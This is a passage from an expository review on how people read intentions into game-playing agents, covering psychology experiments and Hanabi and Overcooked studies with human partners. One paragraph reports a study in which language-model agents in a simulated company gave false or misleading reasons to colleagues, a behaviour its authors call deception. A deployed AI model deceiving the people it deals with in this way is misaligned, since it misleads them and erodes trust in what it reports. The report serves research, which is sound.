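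People apply the same reasoning to actions that involve no words. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* reports six experiments that used word learning as a test case. Listeners drew very similar conclusions from what a speaker said and from gestures such as pointing. They took into account what the speaker knew, and they stopped drawing the conclusion when the gestures were not intended to communicate. A silent partner in Overcooked can therefore prompt the same reasoning, provided that the person takes its movement as an attempt to communicate.

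### When a movement has no practical aim

People can usually tell the goal of an efficient movement by watching it. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, studied how people interpret movements that achieve nothing. They showed 128 American adults a cartoon character called Tim, who kept jumping and then sliding to one side and back, switching sides each time. For 26 of the viewers, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, and Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour, which all 26 gave as his intention.

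The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Fifty said Tim meant to make those movements, with replies such as "to jump, and then slide". Thirty-three said he had an aim beyond the movements themselves, such as reaching something overhead, and fewer suggested dancing, exercise or entertainment (some people gave more than one answer). Only two said he had no intention.

The answers reflected what people believed about the movements. Of the people who took the movements to be the goal, 36 out of 43 expected the left-right pattern to continue. Of those who had named an outside aim, 15 out of 26 did, about what guessing would produce. In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim along the same path while he slept, and none of 30 viewers said that he intended the movements. Schachner and Carey also checked whether people describe movements whenever they are stuck for an answer, by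 asking what Tim was keeping secret. People didn't do this, and most said that they didn't know or that he had no secret.

Their third experiment is the closest to the agent with the onion. Tim held a star and stood some way from a box with a star on it. One group saw him jump twice towards the box, and 28 of the 30 viewers said he had a goal beyond the jumping, such as putting the star inside. None thought the jumping itself was his goal. Four other groups saw him jump towards the box and away again, in two to five stretches. In each of these groups, 10 to 13 of the 30 viewers thought the jumping itself was his goal.

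More repetitions did not clearly raise that number. It mattered that jumping back and forth is a bad way to get to a box. Whether Tim finished where he had started did not matter, which counts against the idea that people react to an action's failure to change anything. By the same logic, an agent that keeps returning an onion to the counter looks odd because this is a bad way to make soup, not because the kitchen ends up unchanged.

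Schachner and Carey use Bayesian reasoning to explain the order in which people try these ideas. A person could want to make any of countless movements for its own sake, so each of these aims starts out improbable, and "he just wanted to jump" becomes the best explanation only when no outside aim fits. Even then, some viewers gave an outside aim, writing that Tim was teasing the box or wanted people to notice the star in his hand. Schachner and Carey counted both as outside aims, although wanting people to notice something is already close to sending a message.

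Tim's eyes and human name probably raised the numbers in the experiments, as did the question "What was Tim's intention?", which suggests that he had one. An Overcooked agent also looks somewhat human, since it appears on the screen as a cook, but nobody asks players in an ordinary game what it intends, unless they ask themselves.

### From a purpose to a message

Odd movements have an advantage as signals. According to *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, people expect efficient behaviour, so blatantly inefficient behaviour catches their attention, and even infants look at it for longer. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked which odd movements people take for communication. They proposed that people expect a communicative movement to quickly make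 clear that it isn't meant to change anything in the physical world.

Inefficiency alone is not enough to make a movement seem meant for the person watching. Somebody who zigzags towards a door wastes a lot of steps but is still going to the door. Royka and colleagues were interested in what they called rare movements, which hardly any practical aim would produce, such as a thumbs-up. Repeating an ordinary movement without changing anything is an easy way to make it rare.

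In their first study, Royka and colleagues showed people a moving dot that represented a person walking, and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with somebody watching from above. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative it looked, with a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication. In the second study, adding repetitions to a path while keeping everything else the same raised the ratings. The third study added physical barriers that gave the walker a practical reason to take the same path. The average rating was 4.64 out of 7 without the barriers and 2.99 with them, so people were responding to the lack of a practical explanation and not just to the shape of the path.

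Royka and colleagues also wrote a formal model of the judgment. Let $W$ stand for the possibility that the walker has a practical aim, $G$ for all the practical goals they might have, and $a$ for the movements:

$$p(W \mid a) \propto \sum_{g \in G} p(a \mid g)\,p(g \mid W)\,p(W).$$

The model calculates how likely each possible practical goal was to produce the path. If none was likely to, the path probably wasn't practical, and it should look like communication. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings. One of its two biggest errors was to underestimate how communicative people found paths that went out and then back along the same line to the starting point. The onion follows the same pattern when it leaves the counter and returns to it.

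The later studies used videos of a woman moving her hands. In one, Royka and colleagues asked 59 Americans and 59 Tsimane', members of a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, whether anyone else was in the room with her. After movements that were both strange and repeated, the Americans said yes in 95 percent of trials and the Tsimane' in 79 percent. After ordinary movements such as wiping her hands, the Americans said she was alone in 75 percent of trials and the Tsimane' in 68 percent.

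The last study asked people what the woman was doing. When she made strange, repeated movements, 81 percent of the American answers that mentioned either communication or a practical purpose described communication. Over a third of all the American answers mentioned neither, and many of those may have just described the movement, like "to jump, and then slide".

The same odd movement can seem to be its own goal or a message. Royka and colleagues found that people take it as a message if an observer is present, but fall back on the idea that the agent just wanted to make the movement if nobody is there to receive a message.

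This helps to explain why a person thinks an agent's odd moves are meant for them. In a two-player game the person is the observer, so a message could not be meant for anyone else. They also share a score with the agent, so it would make sense for the agent to tell them things. Once they decide that the onion is a message, they still have to work out what it means, and they can find an answer in the plates on the counters.

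A game with an agent differs considerably from these studies. Royka and colleagues presented the dot as a person, and in several studies they told participants that communication was possible. They also told them that the communicative movements followed a convention, even if an unfamiliar one. People who know their partner is a program may not expect it to communicate. But players in a cooperative game have more reason to look for messages than people watching a dot.

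### Unpredictable machines and quick judgments

People are more inclined to see a mind in a machine when it surprises them. The main evidence comes from *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010). In one study, people who reported that their computer malfunctioned more often also said it seemed to have more of a mind. This is only a correlation, and people who see their computer as wilful may also remember its failures better. But in three further studies, people attributed more mental states to gadgets or robots that behaved unpredictably than to predictable ones.

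The usual explanation is that people want to understand and predict the things they deal with, and attributing a mind to those things is a familiar way to do it. If so, people should do this more when prediction matters more. In another of the studies, people who watched videos of a robot and earned money for predicting what it would do saw it as more humanlike than people who earned nothing for their predictions. A player whose score depends on guessing an agent's next step is in a similar position.

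Bad outcomes may have a similar effect. Waytz also describes experiments by Morewedge in which people played games for money with an unknown partner. After losses or unfair offers, they were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. In Overcooked, people would then look hardest for intentions just after a collision, when the cause may only be the agent's fixed preference for walking clockwise.

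These results fit some puzzling moves better than others. An agent that plays smoothly and then suddenly does something else is unpredictable in the sense that Waytz and colleagues studied. An agent stuck in a loop is surprising at first, but after the third round anyone can predict what it will do next. The person then still lacks an explanation, and the experiments with Tim and the walking dot are a better guide to how people find one.

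Another proposed explanation is haste. Rosset argued in 2008 that people assume by default that an action is intentional and need further thought to see it as an accident, citing evidence that quick judgments favoured intention. Hughes and colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2012, which leaves the claim in doubt. Waytz cites a related study by Kelemen and Rosset in which adults who had to think about something else at the same time endorsed descriptions of natural events as intentionally caused. But over-reading doesn't depend on haste. Schachner and Carey's participants wrote out their answers in their own words, and hardly any of them said that Tim had no intention.

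### How sure should a person be about the onion?

Suppose that a learned cook puts an onion down and picks it up again three times. The person wonders whether this is a signal. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The person starts out thinking that there is a 0.3 chance that the agent is signalling, and that a signalling agent would behave like this with probability 0.2. Let $r$ be the probability that an agent with nothing to signal would do the same. Bayes' rule gives

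$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{three rounds}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times r}.$$

If the person thinks that aimless loops are very rare, with $r = 0.01$, the answer is 0.90 and they should be fairly sure that the agent is telling them something. If $r = 0.3$, the answer is 0.22, and three rounds with the onion should make them slightly less inclined to believe in a signal than before. The table adds a more sceptical person, who starts at 0.1:

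| Assumed chance of an aimless loop ($r$) | Belief in a signal, starting from 0.3 | Belief in a signal, starting from 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The person in every row weighs the evidence correctly. Someone who ends up at 0.90 goes wrong by assuming that aimless behaviour is rare. Starting out sceptical only partly protects against this mistake. With $r = 0.01$, even the person who began at 0.1 finishes well above one half.

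A person can easily arrive at an estimate as low as 0.01. If a human cook absent-mindedly put an onion down with probability 0.2, and each slip were independent, three slips in a row would have a probability of $0.2^3 = 0.008$. Repetition looks deliberate because accidents seldom repeat. But each of the stuck agent's rounds leads automatically to the next, so the rounds are not independent. Three rounds then have the same probability as one, 0.2, and the person should be exactly as unsure as before they saw the onion move.

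People can learn how much pointless movement to expect from an agent. *Beyond rationality* (Jara-Ettinger) reports that people quickly learn an agent's idiosyncratic movements and discount them when working out what it is trying to do. A person who has played with an agent for a while may therefore raise their estimate of $r$. But a learned agent doesn't have a single rate. It may almost never loop in the kitchens it trained in, yet loop constantly in a kitchen with plates on the counters. Somebody who learned the low rate from ordinary play will wrongly apply it to the kitchen with plates, which they may have left there themselves.

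### Is it a mistake at all?

Apart from the false beliefs about agents discussed so far, people dispute whether words like "wants" and "intends" are a mistake in themselves, and much of this dispute now concerns language models. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated company, where each had to help assign work on behalf of an employee. Two employees had told colleagues in confidence that they refused to work with a man called Bob because he had harassed them. When others asked for reasons, these employees' agents could be honest, keep the secret or get the work assigned as the employee wished, but they could not do all three. Of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons.

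Taraz and colleagues call this deception, and they discuss an objection to such language from Summerfield and colleagues (2025) and Gupta and colleagues (2026). As they summarize it, researchers too often observe a behaviour, give it a name from everyday psychology, and then treat the name as proof of a mental state behind the behaviour.

Their reply draws on Dennett. They argue that if you attribute a goal to an agent after watching the first half of a run, you can forecast the second half far better than you otherwise could. The vocabulary is worth keeping because it helps people predict behavior, and using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that the agent has a person's mental states. Their definition of deception also leaves out intent, requiring only that an agent systematically tries to make another believe something false. They concede that it is often hard to tell from a model's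 written reasoning whether it held a belief at a given moment or did something intentionally.

Successful prediction is a reasonable defence of attributing goals to an agent. "It wants to deliver the soup" predicts most of what a cook trained by self-play will do next, and a player who refused to think this way would play worse. But prediction is a weaker test of whether the agent is sending a message. A person who takes the onion for a request to clear the counters, and clears them, will probably see the agent start cooking again, as predicted, even though there was no request.

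It is better to check a prediction on which the two explanations differ. A request needs somebody to receive it, but a stuck agent may well keep moving its onion after the other player has left the kitchen. Summerfield and colleagues' objection applies to a person who checks nothing beyond the cleared counters. Freire and colleagues recommend judging such attributions one capacity at a time and separating "as-if" talk of goals from stronger claims about what lies behind the behaviour.

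## What happens in Hanabi when people act on meanings the agent did not intend?

In Hanabi, a person who acts on a message the agent did not intend usually plays a card that doesn't fit. The pair loses a life and the card is discarded, whereas a person who clears the counters because of an onion may lose only a few seconds. Game logs record every hint and every failed card, so researchers can count these mistakes. The best counts come from games with Outer, Intentional and Full, the rule-based agents of Eger and colleagues.

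### How the three agents give and read hints

On each turn, all three agents try the same steps in the same order. They try to play a card they know is playable, then to discard one they know is useless, then to give a hint, and otherwise they discard some other card. They differ mainly in how they choose hints and what they do with the hints they receive.

Outer looks for a playable card in its partner's hand and names the card's colour or rank at random. If it has nothing new to tell about a playable card, it picks any card at random and names a property it hasn't yet mentioned.

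Intentional scores each hint by how well the partner's predicted reaction matches the agent's goal for each card. It predicts that the partner will play a card the hint points to if it could be playable, discard it if it can't be playable but might be one the pair can spare, and otherwise keep it. It also predicts that the partner will leave all the other cards alone.

Suppose the red stack has reached 1 and the other stacks are empty. The partner holds a red 2, a blue 2, a yellow 3, a green 4 and a white 5, and has had no hints. Only the red 2 is playable.

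| Hint | Predicted reaction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Play the red 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Play either of the 2s | Rejected, since the blue 2 would fail |
| Blue, yellow, green or white | Play the card, which could be a 1 | Rejected, since the card would fail |
| 3 or 4 | Discard the card | 1 |
| 5 | Keep the card | 0 |

The Intentional agent says "red" to tell its partner about the red 2. The Outer agent hints at the same card, but half the time it says "2", which leaves a partner who wants to play a card guessing between two.

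Under these rules, whenever a hint from Intentional points to a card that could be playable, the card is playable, so a person who plays it at once has read the hint correctly.

Full gives hints the same way Intentional does and also interprets the hints it receives. It plays the leftmost hinted card that could be playable. If there is none, it discards one that could be useless.

### Over-reading without people

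Eger and colleagues first had the agents play each other. Each pair played 10,000 games with the same set of shuffles, and the score for each game was the number of cards on the stacks, even if the pair ran out of lives.

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Outer and Outer | 12.8 |
| Outer and Intentional | 13.0 |
| Outer and Full | 6.9 |
| Intentional and Intentional | 12.6 |
| Intentional and Full | 14.6 |
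| Full and Full | 17.1 |

Outer and Full are by far the worst pair. Full treats every hint as a request, including the ones Outer picks at random. If Outer happened to say "white" about the hand above, Full would play the white 5, lose a life and destroy the only copy of that card.

Eger and colleagues also give another reason for the low score. Full's hints often leave Outer without enough information to be certain about a card, and Outer doesn't play until it is certain. But Intentional gives hints by the same rules as Full, and its games with Outer still averaged 13.0. The score fell to 6.9 only when Outer's partner also read intentions into Outer's hints, so misreading is the more likely cause of most of the drop.

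In the same comparison, this way of reading hints raised scores with a better partner. Replacing Intentional with Full added 2 points when the other player was Intentional and 2.5 points when it was Full. Two Intentionals scored slightly lower than two Outers because each gave hints that relied on the partner to act on them, but waited for certainty when it received hints itself. Eger and colleagues report that these games stalled.

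Full is only a rough stand-in for a person, because it keeps treating Outer's hints as requests no matter how many cards fail. A person might become suspicious after the first or second failure.

### The experiment with people

For the human experiment, Eger and colleagues recruited players through social media, a board game website and a Reddit forum. The 224 people who finished at least one game played 1,211 games in total. Most were experienced, and 148 said they played board or card games very often. Each person played a first game in a web browser with one of the three agents, chosen at random, and nobody told them which agent it was or how it would behave. The first games used only five deck orders, to limit the effect of luck. People could then play more, each time with a new shuffle and an agent again chosen at random.

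In the first games, people scored higher with Intentional than with Outer (p < 0.0001) or Full (p = 0.03). The difference between Full and Outer was less certain (p = 0.07). The most common scores with Full were slightly higher than those with Intentional, but many people who played with Full did much worse. Over all 1,211 games, people scored clearly higher with Full than with Outer, and the difference between Full and Intentional was no longer significant.

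As people gained experience, their scores with Full improved slightly, but their scores with Outer fell. Eger and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that players learned to expect purposeful hints and were then misled when they happened to get Outer. If so, practice made people over-read Outer's hints more. The scores may also have changed because the later games used fresh shuffles instead of the five fixed decks, or because only people who wanted to continue played them.

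The public logs of the study contain 2,040 games by 228 people. Fukushima and colleagues replayed them under the official rule that a pair scores zero if it runs out of lives. They also counted the failed plays on each side:

| Partner | Games in which the pair ran out of lives | Average score, official rule | Average score of the other games | Failed plays by the person | Failed plays by the agent |
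|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 61% | 7.2 | 18.5 | 686 | 917 |
| Intentional | 26% | 12.1 | 16.4 | 903 | 3 |
| Outer | 82% | 2.9 | 15.9 | 1,921 | 1 |

Outer almost never plays a card unless the card is certain to be playable, so people lost nearly all the lives in its games. In games with Full, the agent made more than half of the failed plays. Full can also read too much into a person's hints, because it interprets them as if people always gave hints the way it does. If someone names a colour just to help Full sort its hand, Full may immediately play the leftmost card of that colour.

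### How risky did the card look?

Good players take risks that sometimes fail, so a failed play doesn't prove that somebody misread a hint. To judge a play, it helps to know how risky it would have looked to someone who took every hint literally.

Fukushima and colleagues call this the literal failure probability. It is the chance that the card fails, calculated only from what the hints state and which cards the player can see. In the simplest case, where the player has no information about the other cards in their hand, it is

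$$\hat p = \frac{\text{unseen copies that would fail}}{\text{all unseen copies that the card could be}}.$$

When the player has information about those other cards, the full calculation covers every possible hand and gives more weight to hands that the remaining copies could form in more ways.

In an example from Fukushima and colleagues, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3, either in the partner's hand or in the discard pile. The deck has two copies of every 2, 3 and 4 and one copy of every 5, which leaves the following cards:

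| Possible card | Unseen copies | Would it fit? |
|---|---:|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies would fit and five would fail, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

The convention gap compares this risk with what actually happened. For $N$ plays, let $\hat p_i$ be the literal failure probability of play $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the card failed and 0 if it fit. Then

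$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

If a player made eight plays like the one above and only one failed, the gap would be 62.5 minus 12.5, or 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the cards failed less often than expected from the literal information, and a negative gap means they failed more often.

The earlier hand with a red 2 and a blue 2 shows why literal risk is not enough to judge a hint. Suppose the person sees no other 2s, and no red cards except the 1 on its stack. After the hint "red", two of the nine unseen red cards would fit, so the literal failure probability is 78 percent. After the hint "2", two of the ten unseen 2s would fit, so the probability is 80 percent.

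Intentional always hints "red" here, and a person who plays the red card succeeds. Outer hints "red" half the time and "2" the other half. A person who responds to "2" by picking one of the two cards at random will fail half the time, so with Outer they fail in a quarter of cases. The two hints, taken literally, leave almost the same risk, so the difference comes entirely from how the agents choose their hints.

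### Similar risks, different results

People's actual plays followed the same pattern. Fukushima and colleagues calculated the literal risk of all 15,472 cards that people played in the logs and, for comparison, of 9,017 plays from games between people on hanab.live.

| Partner | Literal failure probability | Share that failed | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
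| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |

People took nearly the same risks with all three agents, judged by the literal content of the hints, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer as with the other two. About a third of the cards they played were certain to be playable. Of the uncertain plays, 21.7 percent failed with Full, 27.9 percent with Intentional and 52.7 percent with Outer. At these rates, the person's failed plays alone would use up the pair's three lives after about 14 uncertain plays with Full, 11 with Intentional and 6 with Outer.

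The difference is even larger when people played a card right after a hint. These plays failed 7.6 percent of the time with Full, 8.3 percent with Intentional and 30.8 percent with Outer.

People acted on Outer's hints at least as readily as on the other agents' hints. They played a card right after 59.7 percent of Outer's hints, compared with 56.6 percent for Full and 56.1 percent for Intentional. They also favoured recently hinted cards to about the same degree with every agent. In a statistical model of which card people chose, the odds of playing a card fell with each turn since it was last hinted, by about 30 percent with Outer, 31 percent with Intentional and 33 percent with Full. People seem to have read all three agents in much the same way, although only two of them took the next move into account when choosing hints.

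Outer's hints gave slightly more information than the other agents' hints. On average, they ruled out 39.0 percent of the remaining possibilities across the person's whole hand, compared with 36.5 percent for Full and 36.2 percent for Intentional. But they pointed to more cards at once, and only 43.5 percent of those cards were playable, compared with 57.4 percent for Full and 59.3 percent for Intentional. A player who waited and combined several hints could make good use of this information, but it was less useful to someone who took each hint as a request to play a card immediately.

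### Cards that no hint had pointed to

Players occasionally play a card that no hint has pointed to. These cards made up about 5 percent of plays, both in human pairs and with the agents. In human pairs, 22.3 percent of them failed, far below the 68.5 percent expected from the literal information. With the agents, 84.3 percent failed, above the expected 72.2 percent.

The three agents never use a hint about one card to request another card, so anyone who acted on such a request had imagined it. These people may have been following the hanab.live convention in which players use hints this way.

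But these plays could also fail unusually often even if nobody imagined a hidden message. The agents tend to hint at playable cards first, so a card they have passed over is less likely to be playable than the literal calculation assumes. Fukushima and colleagues consider this explanation, and their simulations include a rule-based agent called Flawed that doesn't look for hidden messages and gambles on any card with at least a 25 percent chance of fitting. When Flawed played cards that no hint had pointed to, 82.3 percent failed, compared with the predicted 68.6 percent.

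The pattern also appears with learned agents. Fukushima and colleagues paired a first-level Off-Belief Learning agent, which takes past moves almost literally, with a fifth-level one. Of the first agent's plays of this kind, 77.6 percent failed, compared with the predicted 58.2 percent.

Some of the people's failures may therefore come from reading too little into their partner's behaviour. If Intentional has plenty of hint tokens but keeps giving no hint about a card, the person has a reason not to play it. A person who ignores this may lose a life without having imagined a message.

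The results for the individual agents are consistent with both explanations. With Outer, 86.3 percent of these cards failed, compared with a predicted 70.2 percent. With Intentional, 87.4 percent failed, compared with a predicted 73.0 percent. The difference for Full was smaller, at 77.3 percent compared with a predicted 72.2 percent, and could be due to chance.

### Did people really misread Outer?

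Weaker players probably did not get Outer more often, because the server chose the agent at random for every game. The convention gap was larger with Full than with Outer for 57 of the 69 people who played with both, and larger with Intentional than with Outer for 58 of the 64 who played with both. Among people who played at least three games with each agent being compared, the corresponding counts were 22 of 22 and 20 of 21.

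Two participants made 53 percent of all the human plays, while the median participant played only two games. But the result doesn't depend on those two participants. Without them, the gap was 23.8 points with Full, 21.2 with Intentional and 6.3 with Outer. With every participant weighted equally, it was 19.4 points with Full, 19.7 with Intentional and 4.9 with Outer. The ranking of Full and Intentional changes with the method, so the data don't show which one people understood better.

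People also chose which cards to play, so they might have played different kinds of cards with different agents. Fukushima and colleagues adjusted for the literal risk of each card, the number of hints that had pointed to it, and how much of the deck was left. The adjusted failure rates were 15.9 percent with Full, 16.5 percent with Intentional and 33.6 percent with Outer, close to the unadjusted rates. The comparison is still observational, so other differences between the plays could remain.

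The difference between the agents is well supported, but it's harder to show what people were thinking. The logs record that somebody played a red card after a red hint, but not whether they took the hint as a request, noticed that the card might be playable, or had a habit of playing whatever their partner had just pointed to.

Fukushima and colleagues simulated a player with this habit, which always played the newest card that the latest hint had pointed to. With a partner that chose which cards to hint at randomly, about 71 percent of its plays failed, as expected from the hints' literal information. With IGGI, a rule-based agent that favours playable cards when hinting, only 31.2 percent failed, compared with an expected 46.7 percent. The simulated player had no theory about either partner. A person with the same habit would also do well with one agent and badly with another.

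A nonzero convention gap, whether positive or negative, does not show how a player interpreted the hints either. The gap averages zero if a partner's choices carry no information beyond the literal content of the hints. With Outer the gap was positive, meaning that people's cards failed less often than the literal information predicted. This makes sense because Outer looks for a playable card before it falls back on random hints. People can therefore gain something from treating its hints as requests and still expect too much of them. A negative gap, as with the cards that no hint had pointed to, can arise because the agent hints at playable cards first.

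Some of the failures may have little to do with the partner's intentions. In the games with agents, people played 1,205 cards with a literal failure probability above 90 percent, and nearly all of them failed. These cards made up about a third of people's failed plays, compared with about 15 percent in human pairs. For most of them, the hints and visible cards had already ruled out success. A player might have trusted a hint too much to check, but could also have misread the board or stopped caring about a game that was going badly. Forgetting a hint is less likely, because the screen showed past hints below each card.

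The difference between first and later games loosely fits Eger and colleagues' idea that people learned to expect purposeful hints. Fukushima and colleagues separated the games that used the five fixed decks, nearly all of which were a participant's first, from the later ones. From the first group to the later games, the gap rose from 19.4 to 24.8 points with Full and from 17.9 to 20.6 with Intentional, but fell from 7.8 to 5.9 with Outer. This pattern would appear if people came to rely more on the agents' intentions. But only 122 of the 228 participants made any plays in the later games, and the two most active players strongly affect those results.

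The most plausible explanation is that people treated Outer's hints as requests more often than its rules justified, and lost lives as a result. We don't know how many of the 1,921 failed plays with Outer came from this mistake. The rates also can't simply be applied to learned agents. Outer's random hints contain no request, whereas a red hint from one of Foerster and colleagues' learned agents is a request about the newest card, which may not be red. A person could fail with either kind of hint, but only the learned agent's hint follows a convention that the person could learn.

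### When reading more into a hint pays

People could avoid these mistakes by taking every hint literally, but that would hurt their play with a good partner. Fukushima and colleagues compared the card people played on each turn with the card in their hand that was least likely to fail if hints were taken literally. If several cards tied, the researchers used the newest.

| Partner | Card the person played: share that failed | Literally safest card: share that would have failed |
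|---|---:|---:|
| Another person | 5.3% | 15.6% |
| Full | 14.4% | 22.5% |
| Intentional | 17.6% | 23.0% |
| Outer | 34.4% | 35.8% |

With a human partner, people's choices failed only a third as often as the literally safest cards would have. Their choices also did better than the safest cards with Full and Intentional, but with Outer the difference was too small to rule out chance. By passing over the safest card with Outer, people accepted an extra 7.2 percentage points of literal risk for no clear benefit.

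This comparison changes only which card the person plays on turns when they did play one. It doesn't show what would happen if they followed the safest-card rule for a whole game or sometimes waited for another hint. Waiting may be better with Outer. Two Outers playing together wait until they are certain, and they averaged 12.8 points in Eger and colleagues' simulations.

Learned agents can also gain from reading beyond the literal content of hints when their partner was trained in the same way. Fukushima and colleagues paired one trained model from each of five levels of Off-Belief Learning with a copy of itself. At the first level, the cards played had an average risk of failure of 7.8 percent, judged from literal information alone, and 6.3 percent failed. At the fifth level, the average risk judged this way was 24.1 percent, but only 2.4 percent failed. The average score rose from 21.1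 at the first level to 24.2 at the fifth.

An agent can also be built to use information from how people act. *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* (2020) describes agents that treat a person's actions as evidence of a plan and can also use the timing of those actions. A long pause before a hint could then affect how the agent interprets the hint, even if the person only stopped to think.

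## Does the same happen in Overcooked, where there are only movements to read?

People probably over-read their partners in Overcooked too, but researchers can't count the mistakes as they can in Hanabi. A Hanabi hint has a literal meaning, so researchers can calculate how risky a play should have looked. When a cook stops in a corridor, there is no literal meaning to compare with what the other player inferred. The existing evidence comes from learned agents, apart from two simple scripted cooks that researchers paired with them.

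### Every message is also a move

A cook in Overcooked can't give hints, so it can signal to its partner only by waiting, standing in the way, facing a counter or putting something down. Each of these also takes time or changes the kitchen.

In Counter Circuit, a ring-shaped kitchen with a long counter in the middle, one cook can put onions on the counter for the other to pick up on the far side, which saves the walk around. But a cook may also put an onion down to free its hands for a dish, or because it is stuck, and the onion looks the same in every case.

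A partner can learn even more from an ingredient in a pot. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds a kitchen where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but mixing the ingredients earns nothing. The first tomato in an empty pot starts the soup and also shows the partner which soup to make, so it is at least a cue.

Agents trained in the original game may have developed few signals of their own. Gessler and colleagues point out that cooks who can see the whole kitchen might not need to communicate. Each can work out the best joint plans from the current situation and carry out its part of one. The cooks fail only if they pick plans that clash immediately. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' version with hidden information, some kitchens require partners to work out a shared code while they play. All the training methods they tested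 struggled with many of the new kitchens, especially the ones that require a shared code.

### A pause in the corridor

In an invented Overcooked kitchen, eight floor squares form a ring around a central counter. The pot is at one corner, and the onions and serving counter are at the opposite corner, four steps away in either direction. A person carrying a finished soup has taken one step from the pot. A learned agent carrying an onion has taken one step towards them from the opposite corner. One empty square separates them, and the agent stops.

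If the person takes the pause to mean "you go first", they step into the empty square and expect the agent to back away. If they take it to mean "I am stuck", they turn around and carry the soup the other way. If they think it means nothing, they might wait a step to see what the agent does next. The table shows how many time steps pass before the soup gets to the serving corner, assuming that the person turns back after one failed attempt to move:

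| What the person does | Agent backs away and goes around | Agent stays where it is | Agent walks on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps forward ("you go first") | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Turns around ("I am stuck") | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Waits one step ("nothing") | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The best response depends on the agent. Stepping forward works only if the agent really is giving way. Turning around works unless the agent turns around too, because then the two meet again on the far side of the ring.

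If the person steps forward just as the agent starts walking again, both try to enter the same square and neither moves. The agent looks exactly as it did when it paused, so a person who believed it was waiting for them can keep believing so while the two block each other.

Such encounters can last much longer than a step or two. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one between two learned agents. One was trying to take a plate to the pots, while the other was trying to fetch a plate and didn't make way. They blocked each other for about 11 seconds and took another 7 to resolve the conflict. At the game's speed of roughly 400 time steps a minute, 11 seconds is more than 70 steps, over three times as long as an onion soup usually takes to cook. A version of the second agent that had also practised with copies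 of itself did not have this problem.

### A fixed route and a clear intention

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with 130 students, more than half of whom had never played Overcooked. Each student played ten one-minute games, two in each of five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played one game with COLE, the researchers' own agent, and one with an agent trained by one of four older methods. After every game, the students rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" from 1 to 7.

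People rated COLE's intentions as the clearest in three of the kitchens. In Coordination Ring, a small ring-shaped kitchen, it came slightly behind MEP, an agent trained with a deliberately varied collection of partners. Li and colleagues looked at the recorded games and found that MEP always went counterclockwise, so people could easily adapt their routes to it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which could lead to more conflicts. Li and colleagues call the favourable ratings of MEP "misconceptions" that came from its fixed strategy.

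That seems a little unfair to the students. Someone who knows that the agent always goes counterclockwise can predict its route, which is most of what they need in a narrow kitchen. They over-read the agent only if they also think it chose this direction for a reason or to help them. A rating of "I understand the agent's intentions" is consistent with either belief. The explanation also comes from watching games afterwards, and nobody tested it by making MEP vary its route to see whether the ratings would fall.

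People did not favor the fixed route in every case. When students compared their two partners after all ten games, those who had played with MEP leaned towards saying they understood COLE better, averaging 0.61 on a scale where 1 meant a strong preference for COLE.

A person who learns to read one agent's route may also misread the next agent's. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, compared agents that had trained separately by self-play in many different kitchens. In the same corner of Coordination Ring, some agents carrying an onion set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. When agents carrying an onion stood just below a pot in Counter Circuit, some turned to the pot and others walked on to the left, so a person who sees an agent there can't safely assume it is about to fill the pot.

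### Felt cooperation and ignored onions

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, compared how cooperative people thought an agent was with what the person and the agent did for each other. They recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Each played 16 rounds with four kinds of learned agents in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make soup alone. In Forced Coordination, the ingredients are on one side of a counter and the pots are on the other, so the cooks have to pass things across.

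The researchers looked for cases in which one cook's action made a later action by the other possible, such as leaving an onion on a counter that the other then picked up. They counted a handover as constructive if the object ended up in a delivered soup and didn't just go back and forth. They also calculated how often the agents failed to take up a handover that the person had started:

| Agent | Constructive handovers per round: Counter Circuit / Forced Coordination | Person's handovers not taken up: Counter Circuit / Forced Coordination |
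|---|---:|---:|
| COLE | 1.9 / 11.4 | 70% / 38% |
| MEP | 0.9 / 8.7 | 82% / 40% |
| HSP | 1.4 / 12.1 | 81% / 41% |
| FCP | 1.0 / 7.1 | 98% / 37% |

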